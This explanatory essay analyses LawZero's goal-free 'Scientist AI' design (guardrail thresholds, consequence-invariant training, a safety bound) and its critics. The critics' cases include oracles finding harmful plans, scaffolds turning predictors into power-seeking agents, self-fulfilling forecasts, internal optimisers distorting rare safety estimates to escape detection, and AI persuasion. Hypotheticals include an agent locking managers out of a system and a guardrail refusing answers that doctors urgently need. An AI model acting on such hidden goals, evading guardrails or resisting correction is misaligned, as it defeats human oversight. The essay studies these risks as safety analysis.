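The predictor can produce its answer in one quick pass, or more slowly by using another model, the Explainer. The Explainer generates relevant statements, such as the one about step Y. The predictor gives each a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities. The slower method should be more reliable, and it produces a list of stated reasons that people can inspect.

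The third stage is a guardrail, which determines whether the user sees the 55%. The surrounding software asks the predictor how probable a harmful event $H$ would be if the system released the answer, and how probable it would be if the system didn't. The designers decide what counts as $H$. LawZero supposes that the probability with the answer is 30%. Suppose it is 1% without. Bengio and colleagues compare the two in log-odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

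$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.7$$

Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. If the difference reaches a threshold the designers set, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. A threshold of 0.1, for example, would block any answer that raised the odds by more than about a tenth, including this one. A manager who asked how many patients will miss their appointments next week would presumably get an answer.

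Withholding an answer isn't always the cautious choice, though this rule treats it as one. If a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact, withholding the answer may harm the patient. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

### Training that ignores consequences

The guardrail depends on honest estimates of harm from the predictor it guards. If training produced a predictor that skewed its answers to bring about some outcome, that predictor could skew its estimates of harm too. The main safeguard against this is consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a predictor's answers never influence which version of the predictor the developers end up with.

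Suppose LawZero trained two versions of a predictor for hospitals. It could keep the one that better fitted a fixed set of past records. It could not try both in real hospitals and keep the one whose hospitals had shorter queues, because that would favour a version that nudged managers toward shorter queues. It could not even keep the version whose forecasts were more accurate after release, since a forecast can help make itself come true. It could add the hospital results to a later dataset, as ordinary records, for a new training run.

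The predictor can still learn about consequences under this rule. The guardrail needs it to estimate what its own answers would cause, and training can include such questions. The developers score it on how close its estimate is to the posterior, never on whether the outcome was good.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which uses symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling that swaps futures with equal prior probability and leaves the past alone, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor $Q$ with its answers relabelled to match. The training objective $J$, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior, must satisfy

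$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

Suppose that, under the prior, next year's new scanner is equally likely to go to the north or the south hospital. An objective that favoured predictors whose answers helped the north hospital get the scanner would give a different score if the two hospitals were swapped, so it would break the rule. The posterior passes this test. The formal requirement applies to each training update as well as the objective, but individual predictors may fail the test, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

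In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published predictions influence the direction. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't draw the number toward 7 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −7. It could still draw the number toward 0, because flipping the number line leaves 0 in place. The symmetry therefore prevents only some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues haven't worked out how much it prevents in realistic cases. They also say it would be difficult to confirm from a system's outputs that its training met the formal requirement.

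### The safety bound

Training that ignores consequences does not directly favour a dangerous predictor, but it might produce one by accident. Theorem 5.26 in the paper bounds the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail throughout its deployment would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen amount $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answered anything.

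The theorem groups all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which is their score on the objective $J$. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, though they make different mistakes. The bound is

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \leq C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step $t$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If one predictor in 100 is dangerous and the multiplier is the same, the bound is 10, which guarantees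 nothing because no probability is greater than 1.

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. Showing that the product is small is harder than proving the bound.

Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They imagine Scientist AI as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to many users, the chatbot would have to make each of them a little more vulnerable over a long series of conversations, and the guardrail would have to pass its replies each time. Take 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, and suppose that one predictor in 100 would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that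 made all of them would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is reassuring almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 had a single general flaw, such as underrating the harm of flattery. That flaw might cause most of the 10,000 errors at once, and the dangerous share of predictors could then be close to one in 1,000. The design offers some protection, because questions about harm must make up a minimum share of the training, so a flaw like this should raise the loss. But Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little change in loss.

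The other assumption is that training does not push toward the dangerous predictors. Training favours some predictors within a band over others because it responds to features such as the slope of the loss. It would concentrate on dangerous predictors only if those features happened to distinguish them from the rest. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely when no part of the training signal depends on consequences. They apply the same reasoning to a hidden optimiser, a goal-seeking process that might form inside the network, because it too would have to maintain a coordinated set of errors.

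Nobody can compute $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. For now the theorem is most useful for identifying what LawZero would have to show.

The argument also requires the posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. Suppose the system released 40 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If their effects added up, they would multiply the odds of harm by almost 55, even though each answer passed the guardrail. Anyone who deployed the system would have to show that the effects couldn't add up this way, or limit the total increase.

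Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about training. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result doesn't require dangerous predictors to be rare, but it applies to the limit of unlimited computation, and real developers would stop well before that.

### What the argument leaves out

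The argument addresses only the risk that the predictor itself is misaligned. It doesn't cover people deliberately using an honest predictor to do harm, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. For example, the theorem doesn't rule out the predictor wrongly judging an experiment safe and people dying as a result. The posterior could also be wrong about a danger if the data didn't contain enough information to recognise it.

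Bengio and colleagues state the requirements for the text-marking step but give no finished procedure. This seems a serious gap, since the rest of the design depends on that step. Software would have to separate claims from facts across a huge amount of text. A language model is an obvious candidate, but using one would bring in the kind of system LawZero wants to avoid. LawZero would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest, however, that experiments on a converted language model could still provide some evidence.

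The theorem doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors that interact. This matters for the claim that most of AI's value is available without goals, because useful systems often have to search, run experiments and respond to the results. Bengio and colleagues would put these activities in separate code whose goals people can read and check. The whole system could then be an agent even though the predictor isn't. They accept that the design and safety of such systems are future work.

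LawZero (2026) claimed when it announced the paper in July that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The claim has some basis for the predictor alone, because the same objective rewards accurate estimates and penalises coordinated deception. But users clearly face some trade-off, because the guardrail withholds some useful answers and the predictor can't learn by trial and error from the effects of its own outputs, as today's agents can. Companies may not accept these limitations while their competitors sell agents.

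### Evidence and plans

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI. LawZero's published experiments concern other systems. In one paper that LawZero lists among its research, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues found that existing language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity.

The closest available evidence is about one property that Scientist AI should have, which is that its probabilities are consistent with each other. In the toxin example, a model that gives step Y a probability of 60%, and the recipe 85% if step Y holds and 10% if it doesn't, should give the recipe 55% overall. If it answers 70% when asked directly, it contradicts itself. LawZero's training objective penalises such contradictions. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven leading language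 models avoid them without that training. He asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't see its other answers. In place of step Y, a question might use whether a news source was careful, which the model had to infer from the source's record.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with direct answers that differed from the ones implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 contradicted themselves substantially, and still did when Potash reworded the questions. For some models, the contradictions were largest on claims with several linked parts, when the evidence was described only in words. Within every model, larger contradictions tended to accompany larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62).

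Some of this is encouraging for LawZero, because a contradiction can reveal an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the true one. That is useful for a system that will mostly face open questions. But the best ordinary models already have much of this consistency, so LawZero will need other evidence that its training is worthwhile. Consistency also doesn't show that a system is disinterested, since a system that slanted its answers to steer people could keep them consistent with each other.

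In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to fund its work. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero intends to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

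According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, LawZero first wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, and might later produce a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. With the guardrail, the hospital would keep its scheduling agent, and Scientist AI would estimate the harm from each change before the agent could make it. But a capable agent might search for harmful changes that Scientist AI wrongly rates as safe, and the theorem doesn't cover such an adversary.

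## The case that removing goals gives little protection

People can accept that a predictor like Scientist AI would have no goals and still doubt that this makes it safe. On this view, much of the danger comes from capability itself. A powerful system without goals could give people a harmful plan, or somebody could build an agent around it. They also question whether a forecast can be neutral when its readers act on it, and whether training a system to predict produces only a predictor.

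### Harmful plans from systems that want nothing

Karnofsky's tool AI would score possible actions and show people the best one. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that leaving people to take the action removes less of the danger than it seems to, because the tool still needs, like an agent, a model of the world, a measure of what the user wants and a way of searching for plans. It can't examine every possible plan, so its answer also depends on which plans the search reaches. If the measure omits something important, a strong search will tend to find plans that sacrifice it.

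Suppose the hospital asks an oracle for the booking procedure with the shortest waits. One procedure in 10,000 cuts the recorded waits dramatically, because its booking form is so long that the sickest patients give up. An oracle that compares ten procedures has about a 0.1% chance of coming across one like this. An oracle that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one, since

$$1 - 0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

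The second oracle will put that procedure at the top of its list because the procedure scores highest. This oracle no more has a goal of harming patients than the first does, and differs only in having searched more thoroughly.

A manager might spot the problem with the form, but people can't check every answer this way. Yudkowsky gives the example of a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can tell what the protein will do by reading the sequence. Users could demand plans they understand, but then the search would favour explanations that people find convincing, and some of those would be wrong.

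The pseudonymous writer Veedrac took the argument further in 2022 with a story, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. In it, a text predictor has no wishes, keeps no memory between uses, and can do at most about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the predictor names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short program that would prompt the predictor for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code.

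The user reads the program and doesn't run it. If he had, it might have crashed or sent thousands of emails. But some of its calls to the predictor might also have returned code to coordinate the others. Later calls could have improved that code, until a large and increasingly organised group of programs had spread across the local computers, all in pursuit of paperclips. Nobody trained the predictor to do this. Veedrac's explanation is that a self-improving agent is a very good answer to the question, and the predictor was good at finding answers. Forbidding the predictor to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could propose calling a different model.

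The best reply is partly in the story itself, where the user decides not to run the program and nothing tries to change his mind. Veedrac accepts that people can hold back much more easily when no intelligent agent is working to get the program run. *Agents are dangerous* gives another reason to worry more about agents, which is that only an agent's model of the world limits where it can search for means. The hospital's oracle searches among booking procedures because the managers asked about them. If the sickest patients stop coming, the managers can bring back the old form, and the oracle won't hide the complaints from them.

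A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also objects that it presents an intuition as if it were an argument, and that the power to optimise is clearly not independent of agency. The objection is fair for the later part of the story, where Veedrac mostly asserts that many ten-second thoughts add up to an intelligence explosion. The earlier part has held up better, because a program that gets code from a model and then runs it was a strange idea in early 2022, but ordinary coding agents now work roughly this way.

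So the reply is convincing for plans that people can understand and reverse, but much weaker for a plan that does permanent damage the first time anyone tries it. Veedrac suggests that even if people asked an AI only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice might lead them to invent self-replicating machines, which one bad instruction could turn into a catastrophe. This could happen without an agent that resists correction, because there would be no time to correct anything.

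### Turning a predictor into an agent

The agent in Veedrac's story begins as an unexpected answer, but people can also build one deliberately. A scaffold can do this with a language model, and it can do it with a predictor that returns nothing except probabilities. The code lists some possible actions, asks the predictor how likely the goal is after each one, takes the action with the highest probability, and repeats this with the new situation. In symbols, it picks

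$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q(\text{goal} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's answer, $x$ describes the situation so far, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone takes action $a$. This is the utility maximiser's rule with the work divided up. The predictor supplies the probabilities, and the code supplies the values, which are 1 if the goal comes about and 0 if it doesn't.

An honest predictor is especially useful in such an agent because the code can rely on its answers. Suppose locking the managers out of the booking system would make the hospital more likely to meet its target. A predictor with no goals concerning the target, the managers or its own survival would still report that the lockout raises the probability of success, and the code would select the lockout. Every reason a maximiser has to seek power would also apply to the combined system.

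Bengio and colleagues reply that the agency would then be in code that people can inspect, whereas any goals in a model trained by reinforcement learning are hidden in its weights. They also propose limits on how the predictor uses tools. The hospital's scaffold could look up last month's attendance figures if that made the current estimate more accurate, and it would use the figures as evidence for that question only. If a learned component chose what to look up, its developers should train it to improve the estimate, not to bring about a result in the hospital.

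Being able to read the goal is an advantage. An engineer who finds that the code counts only days of waiting can add a term for the nurses' workload, and the predictor will work just as well with the new goal. Nobody knows how to edit a trained network's goals this precisely.

A readable goal doesn't make the agent safe, though. The rule that counted only days of waiting was readable from the start, and the trouble came from what a strong planner would do with it. A running agent might also act to keep the engineer away from the code. And some of the agency may be unreadable. In one arrangement that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, an untrusted agentic model proposes actions and the predictor checks them, so some of the goals are again in a model's weights.

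The reply also depends on the builder being careful. Someone who obtained a copy of the predictor could write the loop without the guardrail, and companies might have commercial reasons to turn predictors into agents. They might then be tempted to train the predictor on how well the agent did its job. Bengio and colleagues warn that this would reintroduce the incentive to steer the world that their design is meant to exclude.

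### Forecasts that change what they predict

People read a predictor's forecasts and act on them, even if nobody connects it to any other system. In a bank run, depositors who fear their bank will fail all withdraw their money at once, which can make it fail. Suppose depositors trust a predictor that publishes the probability of a run this month. If the published figure is below 50%, most depositors stay calm, and the actual chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or more, enough depositors panic to raise the chance to 80%.

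Forecasts of 10% and 80% would both be accurate, because the chance would then match the forecast. A forecast of 30% would be wrong because the chance would then be 10%, and a forecast of 60% would be wrong because the chance would then be 80%. A developer who asks only for accuracy therefore doesn't determine which of the two accurate forecasts the system publishes, even though that affects whether the bank is likely to survive.

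The developer might try to settle the matter by scoring the predictor on what happens after publication. This would introduce a preference that nobody intended. With the logarithmic penalty described earlier (using natural logarithms), a predictor that publishes 10% receives an average penalty of

$$-0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9 \approx 0.33$$

and one that publishes 80% receives about 0.50, so training would favour the calm outcome. That is only luck. If panic raised the chance of a run to 95% instead of 80%, a forecast of 95% would be accurate and its average penalty would be about 0.20. Training would then favour the predictor that causes bank runs, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain calm.

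Bengio and colleagues rule out that kind of scoring, and they divide the problem between the predictor and the scaffold. The predictor treats publication as something the system does to the world. It answers questions such as "If the system publishes 30%, what is the chance of a run?" Each of these has one correct answer (10% in this case), so the predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold then looks for a figure $q$ that would still be right after publication:

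$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

The system finds two forecasts for a bank run, 10% and 80%, and must choose between them by an explicit rule that people have audited. One rule Bengio and colleagues consider acceptable is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event. If the designers had listed bank runs as harmful, the system would publish 10%. The guardrail would lead to the same choice. If the chance of a run with no forecast were also 10%, publishing 80% would multiply the odds of a run by 36, while publishing 10% would leave them unchanged.

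This answers the worry that the predictor would quietly choose an outcome for everyone, but the complete system now selects a forecast partly for its effect on the world. That is enough to meet the weak definition of goal-directedness, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarded system is sensitive to consequences by design. The bank is an easy case because almost everybody wants the same result. If two accurate election forecasts would each help a different candidate, the rule for choosing a forecast would also help choose the winner, and an audit could reveal that rule but not make it neutral.

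Sometimes no published forecast would be accurate. Suppose the central bank would respond to any figure of 50% or more by stepping in and cutting the chance of a run to 10%, while any lower figure would leave the chance at 80%. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then publish a figure that misses by about as little as possible. In this example, it would publish a figure just under 50%, even though the predictor puts the chance at 80%. Withholding the number, or publishing both conditional estimates and explaining the difference, would surely be more honest. The consistency test also changes one forecast at a time and holds the rest fixed, so it could miss a panic caused by the combined effect of gloomy forecasts about ten banks.

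### Optimisers inside the network

Training searches for network weights that predict well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered the possibility that the resulting network will itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal will differ from the one in training. People often compare this to evolution, which selected animals for spreading their genes and produced humans, who make elaborate plans that have nothing to do with genes.

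A predictor could plausibly develop goal-directed search. To predict the next move of a strong chess player, a network probably has to search for strong moves. This is harmless if the network uses the search only to work out what the player will do. The danger is that an internal search could have its own goal, which accurate answers happened to serve throughout training but false ones would serve better once they could achieve something. Until then, the system would look exactly like a predictor with no goal of its own.

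In reply, Bengio and colleagues first point to the target of the training, the Bayesian posterior. They prove that it favours no outcome over another that the prior treats in the same way. Let $\sigma$ again be a relabelling that swaps such futures and leaves the past alone, including the data $D_n$. Then

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

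where $\wedge$ means "and". The middle step works because the relabelling changes neither the data nor any prior probability. The proof is sound, but it is about an ideal that real training only approaches. A harmful internal optimiser would be one of the ways in which a real network fell short of it.

For real networks, they rely on the bound from the previous section and treat an internal optimiser like any other source of coordinated errors. The proof of the bound assumes that training multiplies the dangerous share by at most a fixed factor, $C_{\text{bad}}$. They offer only plausibility arguments that this factor is modest and that the share is tiny.

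Internal optimisers seriously challenge those arguments, because a single goal, like a single general flaw, could cause many errors at once. If internal search is also an efficient way to predict well, networks that use it might be common among the accurate ones. Only those with harmful goals would count as dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues may be right that these are scarce, since training does not reward such goals. However, the original worry was about goals that arise without being rewarded.

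Bengio and colleagues also address knowledge that a network has but doesn't report. The Explainer puts the predictor's reasoning into sentences that people can read. They argue that a dangerous optimiser would have to be visible in those sentences or consistently distort safety estimates, and that training penalises such distortions. This too is an argument from plausibility, and they concede that a network could have beliefs it can't put into words.

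The penalty could also be extremely small. Suppose that 10% of training questions are about safety, and that an optimiser distorts one in 100,000 of those, giving a 1% chance of harm where the posterior gives 30%. With the logarithmic penalty, each distorted answer costs

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.30}{0.01} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.70}{0.99} \approx 0.78$$

more than an honest one. Averaged over all the questions, this adds less than one millionth to the loss, and ordinary errors elsewhere would easily hide it. If a few well-placed distortions were enough to do the harm, the loss would give developers almost no warning. The case for safety would then depend almost entirely on such networks being rare.

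The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which Bengio and colleagues count as a further obstacle to long plans. This helps, but it doesn't rule out such plans. The scaffold may include a history of earlier questions in its prompts about harm, and the same weights could in principle produce the same strategy each time without memory.

Experiments could test some of this. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking many predictors with similar losses, marking some as stand-ins for the dangerous group, and checking whether anything that training responds to, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, distinguishes the marked predictors from the rest. If something did, training could be concentrating on dangerous predictors by accident. If nothing did, that would be some evidence that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, although the result would depend on how closely the stand-ins resembled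 a real internal optimiser.

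## The case that the larger dangers lie elsewhere, or that some agents are safer

Some people think goals matter less than this debate assumes, because AI could contribute to a catastrophe even if no AI system had goals. Criminals or governments could misuse it, it could fail at something people depend on, or institutions could gradually stop needing people. Other researchers agree that agents can be dangerous, but they would change the agents' goals rather than build AI without goals.

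### When people supply the goal

Carlsmith left misuse out of his 5% estimate. But a person who wants to do harm can make the plans, and a system with no goals can provide the expertise they lack. Biological weapons are the usual example. A chatbot might teach an untrained person the laboratory work they would need to release a pathogen.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. All of them could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that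 normally block dangerous requests. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people who had them, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. But the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

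The main result is weak evidence in either direction. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish without a chatbot and 40% with one. So few people finished that one more success in the chatbot group would have made the two groups' counts equal. If chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only about a third of the time.

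Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to make anything dangerous. The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't measure what a trained virologist would gain. The models are also now more than a year old.

Most misuse would also fall short of a permanent loss. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be horrifying, but the survivors could rebuild. To cause a permanent loss, a pandemic would have to kill nearly everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. A small group that used AI to seize power might cause such a loss more directly, if it could keep that power.

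Agents would probably make misuse worse. An agent that could order supplies and run automated equipment might do some of the work the novices failed at. It could also replace human accomplices, who sometimes back out or call the police.

### Failures in systems people depend on

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket launches. It had no goals and could not launch missiles itself, but a different officer might have believed its report.

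AI could increase the risk of accidents just because people use it in more places. If every hospital in a country used the same predictor to plan staffing, one error could leave them all short of nurses in the same week. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a broader scenario from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many lesser harms, including manipulation, hacking and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until some event makes it collapse irreversibly.

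Accident scenarios are usually weakest in claiming that the loss would be irreversible. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. For the loss to be permanent, an accident would have to be far worse than that, or something would have to keep preventing recovery. A broken predictor wouldn't try to prevent recovery, but a capable agent with a reason to protect itself might. An agent authorized to answer an attack would also remove the need for someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.

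### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human control that requires neither malice nor a malfunction. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. A hospital treats its nurses tolerably partly because it can't run without them, and a government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers endangers itself if it ruins or enrages them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. The nearest comparison they offer is countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

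AI could end this dependence by doing the work better or more cheaply. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and countries would feel similar pressure from their rivals. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI later did most of the work and wage taxes supplied only 5% of revenue, the same strike would cost it 2.5%.

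Kulveit and colleagues also think that repairing one institution can weaken another. If wages disappeared and the state shared out the profits from AI, people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. They might live comfortably but have no real say in what their society did. In a worse version, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy, and people couldn't afford to live.

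*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not have to lead to that, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the means of restoring their influence too, because strikes, boycotts and uprisings work only while institutions need people. An automated police force, for example, would have no officers who might refuse an order.

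Jedlička objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice, organise and fight, and he thinks the conflict could stop the trend, reverse it or lead somewhere nobody predicted. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but it shows only that people would probably resist. Their chance of success would depend on when they resisted, because a strike that costs the government 40% of its revenue is a serious threat, while one that costs 2.5% hardly matters.

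*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that people could gradually lose influence without any deliberate or even agentic action by AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many systems contributing to it instead of a single agent. It seems right that no AI would have to seek power, but it is less plausible that the process could happen without agents, because a system that replaces managers, traders and police officers has to choose actions for their results. If AI only gave advice, institutions would still need people to act on it, so avoiding agents might slow the process considerably. Giving every agent the goal its owner intended would not slow it much, because each agent could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

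### Advice and persuasion

People could also keep their jobs and still lose influence to the systems that advise them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person whose oracle can do nothing except send messages. In a simplified notation, it measures the person's loss at time $t$ as

$$\text{Dis}_t = V_{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

where $V_{\text{alone}}$ is what the person could have achieved without the oracle and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is what they can now expect to achieve. The model judges both by the values the person started with. If a manager could once have cut the average wait by five days on her own, and after years of following the oracle's advice can expect to cut it by only three, she has lost two days. Under the model's assumptions, a person's power can decline in this way as the oracle's influence grows, even if their goals never change.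 The model doesn't show how often this happens to real people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, the most common of the severe problems they measured. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so training a chatbot on user approval could make such cases more common.

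*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured influence more directly. In them, 6,923 people exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI changed their ratings more than any group of human persuaders did.

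| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win £1,000. Many returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Conversations with more claims tended to persuade people more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders had given them more false information.

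In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger about matters in which they had little at stake. The experiments can't show whether AI could persuade a society to give up control, or what years of daily conversation with a trusted adviser would do.

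The persuasion results also aren't evidence about a system without goals, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people. But they do suggest that being able to send text gives an AI considerable influence, which an oracle could use if it wanted to steer the hospital's managers.

### Goals with built-in limits

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, favours AI with more explicit goals. He calls this objective-driven AI. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that plans by minimising a cost. Leaving out many details, it chooses the series of actions

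$$a^{*}_{0},\dots,a^{*}_{T-1} = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $f$ is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, from the current state and action, and $C$ is the cost of each state. Engineers would fix part of $C$ in advance, and the system couldn't change that part by learning. LeCun has since described such fixed terms as guardrails. An ordinary language model can produce any text that its training makes likely, including harmful text, whereas an objective-driven system would have to find actions that satisfied its guardrails.

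It matters a great deal whether a guardrail is a penalty or a strict constraint. Suppose the hospital's agent minimises days of waiting, plus a penalty of five for every hour a nurse works beyond a weekly limit. A schedule that saves 300 days and uses 40 extra hours has a penalty of 200, which is less than the 300 days saved, so the agent adopts it. If the limit is a strict constraint, the agent rejects any schedule that exceeds the limit, however many days it would save.

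Even a strict constraint covers only what its designers specified. An agent required to limit nurses' recorded overtime could meet the limit by giving them more paperwork, which they would finish at home without recording the hours. The constraint also won't block a harmful plan if the agent's learned model wrongly predicts that the plan is allowed. LeCun expects engineers to close such gaps gradually, as they did in making jet engines reliable. That is a reasonable hope while people can still correct the system, but Carlsmith worries about an agent capable enough to stop them.

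### Goals written in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that a safer kind of agent already exists. A language agent is a language model in a scaffold that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. A hospital manager could open the file, read the goal "reduce waiting times without exhausting the nurses", and change it. The agent behaves roughly as a person with those beliefs and desires would, so people can predict it with the everyday psychology they use on each other. The argument doesn't assume that the agent really has beliefs or desires.

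Some researchers expect language agents to ease three problems. First, developers often express a goal as a reward that fails to capture it, as with the boat that circled for points, but they can give a language agent its goal in words. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from its training, like the one that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. A language agent can read its goal instead of inferring it from rewards. Third, a language agent's plan is in English, which is easier to read than the reasoning in a network's weights.

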